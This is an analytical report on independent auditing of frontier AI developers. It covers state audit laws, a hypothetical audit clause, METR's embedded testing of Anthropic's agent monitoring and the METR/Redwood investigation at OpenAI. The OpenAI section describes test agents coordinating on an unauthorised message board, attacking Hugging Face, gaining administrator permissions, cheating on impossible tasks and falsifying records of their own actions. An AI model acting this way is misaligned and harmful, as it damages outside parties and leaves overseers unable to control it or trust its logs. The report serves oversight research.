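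Illinois has gone further than any other US state with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. Its audit rule applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), they must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first meet both thresholds if that is later. The auditor assesses whether the developer complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work.

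Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general (Cooley, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the state gets the full text. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the developer shares "full reports", while Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* says the shared reports are summarised and redacted. DLA Piper (2026) found no provision that explicitly gives any state body a right to an unredacted copy. DLA Piper's reading seems the safest because it addresses the question directly, though the attorney general might still obtain the full report during an investigation.

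TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that without national standards, private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations." The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. His reply doesn't address the lack of standards. But the auditor mainly decides whether the developer followed the Act and its own published framework, which is less subjective than deciding whether a model is safe.

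The same narrow purpose limits how much an Illinois audit reveals about any particular test. DLA Piper reports that the auditor must have access to all necessary materials, which could include transcripts. But the auditor could confirm, without rescoring any transcripts, that the developer hired the outside evaluator it had promised to hire and considered the results before release. Passing the annual audit therefore doesn't show that anyone has verified the scores in the developer's system cards.

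California's and New York's frontier AI laws do not require this kind of audit. California's September 2026 law on verification organisations does not require developers to hire one, so what such an organisation can see presumably still depends on its agreement with the developer. Goyal and colleagues list another new California law among recent rules on audits and related assessments, but it covers the much narrower subject of companion chatbots and children's safety. The FRONTIER Act, a bill the US House received in July 2026, would require audits of advanced AI companies.

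Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Each company promises to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who will report to a committee of the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. The accord gives funders, other evaluators and the public no enforceable right to see the records.

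### The audit terms in the invented study

In the hypothetical uplift study, the developer, evaluator, laboratory and funder would all accept the same independent examiner. The funder would choose the examiner from three candidates the others had approved before the study began, and would pay for the first check from the grant. The same audit clause would appear in the grant, the service contract and the subcontract, so no party could use one agreement to block a right granted by another. The participants' consent form would mention the examiner.

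The first check would happen during the developer's 30-day review of the draft, so it would not delay publication. The examiner would regrade all sixty attempts at the hardest procedure from photographs and instrument files, without knowing which group each person belonged to. Sampling would be a mistake because the main finding depends on so few grades. The draft reports 19 successes with the model and 11 without it, a gap of about 2.1 standard errors. If one of those 19 was really a failure, the gap would fall to 1.8, below the usual threshold of two.

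Sampling would work better for the 300 transcripts. The examiner would draw 39 at random, match each one to the developer's billing records, and compare the full bill with the index to look for missing sessions. The developer would show the examiner its deployment log to confirm that every participant used the same model version. The clause would not require anyone to rerun the whole study, which would mean recruiting 60 new people.

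After publication, each party could request one check a year for as long as the developer cited the result, and an extra check at any time if it gave a specific reason. The requesting party would give ten working days' notice, and everyone would suspend deletions immediately. The requesting party would also pay for the check, unless the examiner found an error that changed a published figure, in which case whoever caused the error would pay. The neutral lawyer who settles redaction disputes would also settle disputes about the audit within 14 days.

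The developer could ask the examiner to check the evaluator's records, but the developer could not read the procedures the evaluator was holding back for later models. The evaluator could ask the examiner to check the developer's version and retention records. The examiner would work on the machines of whichever party held the records and take away notes, scores and hashes, but no test questions or participants' names. The funder would receive the examiner's conclusions, and the evaluator would publish them with the report. If anyone refused to cooperate, the examiner could make that public.

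## What outside investigators could see at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested developers' models remotely. That year, METR sent one person to work inside Anthropic. Later that year, it joined Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, at OpenAI's offices to investigate an incident. The two engagements show how terms on access, custody and publication work in practice.

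### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March, David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and information, and that Anthropic staff answered his questions throughout. He found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic soon fixed. METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage.

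Anthropic received Rein's full 26-page report, while only some of METR's staff received even a redacted version. Most of his colleagues therefore could not check his work, although METR was vouching for it. The public at first got a short summary. METR published more in May 2026 in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

The exercise also produced a small set of test questions and transcripts of agents attempting attacks. METR expected both to help Anthropic improve its monitoring, but did not specify who owned them or who kept copies. If Anthropic tunes its monitoring on the questions, they become less useful for testing that monitoring later.

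An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise, and METR and Anthropic had only tentative plans for a follow-up. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers may be more willing to arrange one-off reviews when they expect good results. They also found no formal procedure in METR's public account to follow if Anthropic declined to fix a weakness. Anthropic acted quickly, fixing one fault within a day, but METR has published no requirement that it do so.

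### From two days to six at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on a large number of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. On 28 July, METR published a post on what outsiders should ask after such an incident, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day.

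Two METR employees and one from Redwood, who worked under contract to METR, carried out the investigation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the parties agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
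4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble those in METR's post. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It was a fair question, but also the one most likely to produce an answer in OpenAI's favour. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and METR found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat.

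The agreement left out three other topics from METR's post: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators could therefore establish what the agents did but not how well OpenAI controlled them.

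OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI explained the end date by saying that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, which fits Hugging Face's account. The investigators could not check OpenAI's reason for the start date, because that was also out of scope.

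The plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI then invited the team back twice, for six days in total, and the evidence changed considerably between visits.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | How OpenAI chose the transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then roughly 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | By searching for signs of the break-in |
| 5–6 August | The same set, about 285 in all | The same 1.2 million | As before, but OpenAI now explained the method |
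| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The same 1.2 million | By adding every transcript from the test that matched a simple search for the message board |

Many of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Reassembled, they came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

The full message board arrived late on the last day of the first visit. METR wrote in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions, and on 3 August it sent OpenAI a list of the broader data it wanted. It also offered to proceed with the existing data if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying that collecting the rest would take substantial time.

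During the second visit, the investigators estimated how much they were missing. They took a random sample of messages, picked out the 15 about the Hugging Face attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. They found only three. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 4 to 48 per cent, but most of the relevant activity was probably missing. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated coverage at roughly 30 per cent. It then offered a much larger set of transcripts.

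On the third visit, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them, and another six to a particular agent. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95 per cent of the messages. With 99 of the 100 messages traced, the true figure is unlikely to be below about 95 per cent. Some transcripts were incomplete, so the data covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

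OpenAI arranged the third visit to address gaps that METR had described in its draft. METR could not demand the missing transcripts, but it could measure and report the gaps, which gave OpenAI a good reason to fill them. An evaluator negotiating a contract should therefore insist on the right to publish how complete its data were and who selected them.

### What the investigators could examine and take away

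The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for datasets, and OpenAI decided whether to provide them. They also interviewed nine of the company's researchers in some depth.

About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it prevented anyone outside OpenAI from rerunning a task to see whether the behaviour recurred.

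The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the current time. OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions as a check. The estimates for those were within a few minutes, but METR warns that others could be wrong by hours. OpenAI also attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators noticed nothing to contradict this, though they had no independent copy to compare the transcripts with.

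The team began writing on the premises. After the first visit, OpenAI sent a document with the partial draft and some supporting material to the investigators' outside accounts, and they finished the draft elsewhere. METR does not report taking any transcripts away. Without them, the investigators could not check some details as they wrote. For example, they added one anecdote after leaving and could not confirm whether the agent in it had carried out its plan.

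METR's account of its methods also mentions searches from the first visit that the investigators "no longer recall". A numbered list of every search would have preserved a record of them. OpenAI would have had few grounds for keeping such a list on its premises, because it would have revealed little about the company's technology.

METR took no payment but estimates that it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model do much of the reading. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Some of its mistakes went unnoticed for a while, such as omitting a large amount of data from a chart.

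GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that the model had been deliberately misleading. Using a competitor's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but would have required OpenAI to let its transcripts leave the company. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's premises could have solved both problems, although a less capable model might have made more mistakes.

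### What the falsified transcripts mean for relying on logs

The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, in which an agent had falsified the record of some of its own actions. All the examples were small tests that were obvious once someone looked at them. An earlier search for deception had missed them, and the investigators learned of them only on the third visit. A report based on the first two visits would probably have overstated the transcripts' reliability.

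Secure storage would not have helped, because the agents under test had made these records false from the start. A random check of a few dozen transcripts would probably have turned up at least one of them, but the examiner would still have had to recognise it as false.

The 7 per cent figure is best read as a minimum. The automated search missed at least one case the investigators already knew about, and skilful falsification would be harder to detect. METR argues that if any agent had falsified records extensively and hidden the evidence, the investigators would expect to have seen some intermediate attempts, and they saw none. This argument is good for the period they examined but weaker for the following week, when agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems and the investigators had no transcripts.

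That gap also affects the message board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had obtained administrator permissions that probably let them edit or delete messages. METR considers it unlikely that they did so to any important extent, since they had little reason to and the attempts it saw had failed. A copy made on 13 July and kept where no agent could reach it would have left less doubt about whether messages had been changed or deleted.

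The investigators' best protection was having several records of the same events. They could compare messages on the board with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. They also had the agents' written reasoning, and a search found no evidence that agents had tried to manipulate it. Hugging Face's own account gave them a check that OpenAI did not control. METR's broad findings rest on hundreds of transcripts and thousands of messages, so a few dozen small falsifications do not overturn them, but a claim that depends on one action in one transcript is much less secure.

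Evaluators who receive only a developer's logs should ask what created each log and whether the model under test could have affected it. They should also ask for the model's reasoning, which developers are often reluctant to share.

### How OpenAI could change the report

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording to describe what was missing. If they could not agree on wording for an important omission, a statement at the top of the report would alert readers. The published statement says that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

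OpenAI's strictest limit was on quoting the agents' reasoning. The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of it, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators chose the passages they considered most important and paraphrased others, marking the paraphrases and any phrases they were unsure how to interpret. One of the seven questions was how the agents reasoned, so the limit removed some of the most direct evidence for the answer. It is hard to see how capping the number of quotations would protect intellectual property, unless OpenAI was worried about competitors collecting enough text to train on.

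Other redactions made some estimates impossible to check. For example, agents' working environments sometimes restarted, which erased part of their transcripts. One calculation suggested that the restarts had erased the record of 7.5 per cent of what the agents did after finding the message board. METR believes the true figure is 3 to 4 per cent, but OpenAI redacted the reasons for the lower number. The difference hardly matters to the main findings.

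OpenAI influenced more than the redactions. It commented on successive drafts between 2 and 24 August, and METR says it made corrections and changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. Readers can see where most of the important redactions are, but not which sentences became milder or clearer. OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. OpenAI had read METR's drafts and drawn on the findings, but METR had not seen any of OpenAI's report.

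### Was the investigation independent?

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that some researchers and evaluators worry that developers have too much influence over outside reviews, because they can restrict publication and control access to sensitive information. OpenAI's terms gave it both powers. It set the dates, selected the first transcripts, supplied the model that read them, decided whether the investigators could return, and could delete anything that was not already public. On this view, even honest investigators cannot investigate a company independently while it controls the evidence and the report.

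METR accepts part of this criticism. It writes that it depends on good working relationships with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says these considerations affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. METR thus confirms that it felt a kind of pressure other writers had predicted. It still stands by its substantive conclusions. It also stresses that OpenAI let outsiders into a live investigation, answered questions openly and supplied more data when asked, which it considers a strong precedent.

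The results support METR to some extent. The published report describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacking another company and dozens falsifying their own records, findings OpenAI probably didn't welcome. OpenAI also provided much better data after METR criticised the first set, when it could have stopped after two days if it had wanted only a favourable report.

The critics are right, however, that all of this depended on OpenAI's goodwill. METR's concern about discouraging developers would apply to every later investigation for as long as developers can refuse to take part. An evaluator could always justify a small concession in this way, and readers would not know how many it had made. The investigators could still reach their own conclusions under these terms, but readers have to rely heavily on METR's word. Agreeing on narrower redaction rights before an incident would help, because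 the developer would not yet know what it wanted to hide.

### The terms GovAI researchers proposed

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, drew on both engagements in their September proposals. They want embedded evaluators to have the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as the developer's own employees who do similar risk assessments, or as its senior alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as intended. With that access, the team at OpenAI could have searched for transcripts itself, but it still could not have queried a model that OpenAI's own researchers were unable to use.

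In return for broad access inside the building, evaluators would accept limits on what they could take out of it. They would work on developer-managed devices, with restrictions on copying material elsewhere. The developer could log their activity and have staff screen outgoing files. Lawyers might review the evaluators' notes, or a third party might hold them in escrow. Evaluators might also have to wait before taking a job with a competitor. The paper suggests that, with strong enough restrictions, an embedded evaluator could in some respects be a smaller risk to trade secrets than an employee who can leave for a competitor at once.

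Other fields use similar rules. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank provides a lockable office and workstations, and inspectors can read its records but not change them. In US patent cases, experts may have to read a company's source code on the company's secured computers, without removing copies, while the company logs each inspection.

These comparisons are helpful, but a bank inspector has legal powers that an invited evaluator lacks, so control of the notes matters more for the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues recognise that too much control over notes and records could damage an assessment's credibility. Of their options, escrow addresses this problem best, provided the evaluator can retrieve the notes without the developer's permission. Review by the developer's lawyers alone would leave the developer in control.

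The paper also recommends that evaluators stay permanently instead of visiting for a few days, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and begin by examining how the developer monitors and restricts its internal agents and whether its models behave as intended. Developers would publish a response saying which recommendations they accept and when they will act on them.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a related case for evaluators working inside developers. Apollo argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound. OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind most of the attack,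 so a test before release might never have taken place.

### What happened after the chief executives' promises

OpenAI's Sam Altman followed Amodei in promising to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, a much weaker commitment.

Within about a month, by 15 October, Anthropic had begun giving METR's team employee-like access, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with the consulting firm Accenture and was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. UA.News reports that METR's six researchers received company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

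This is a large improvement on the March pilot, in which one person examined part of the company's monitoring for three weeks. Anthropic's narrower redaction rights also improve on the OpenAI terms.

Six people may still be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and will inevitably leave some things unreviewed. Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of examiners who work permanently inside large banks, but Krell notes that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice.

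Inspectors' effectiveness depends on more than their number. US nuclear plants may have as few as two resident inspectors each, but they have a regulator's legal powers and specialist staff behind them. METR's team at Anthropic is more comparable to the investigation at OpenAI, where three people had to delegate most of their reading to an AI model. METR's team will probably have to do the same. If it uses Anthropic's own models, it will face the same conflict of interest, but with a permanent presence it will have more time to check the models' work.

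OpenAI had shown less publicly. In mid-October, UA.News reported only that the company had promised a similar approach. The Hugging Face investigation does not fulfil that promise. It took place before Altman made the promise, and it gave the investigators selected datasets rather than an employee's access.
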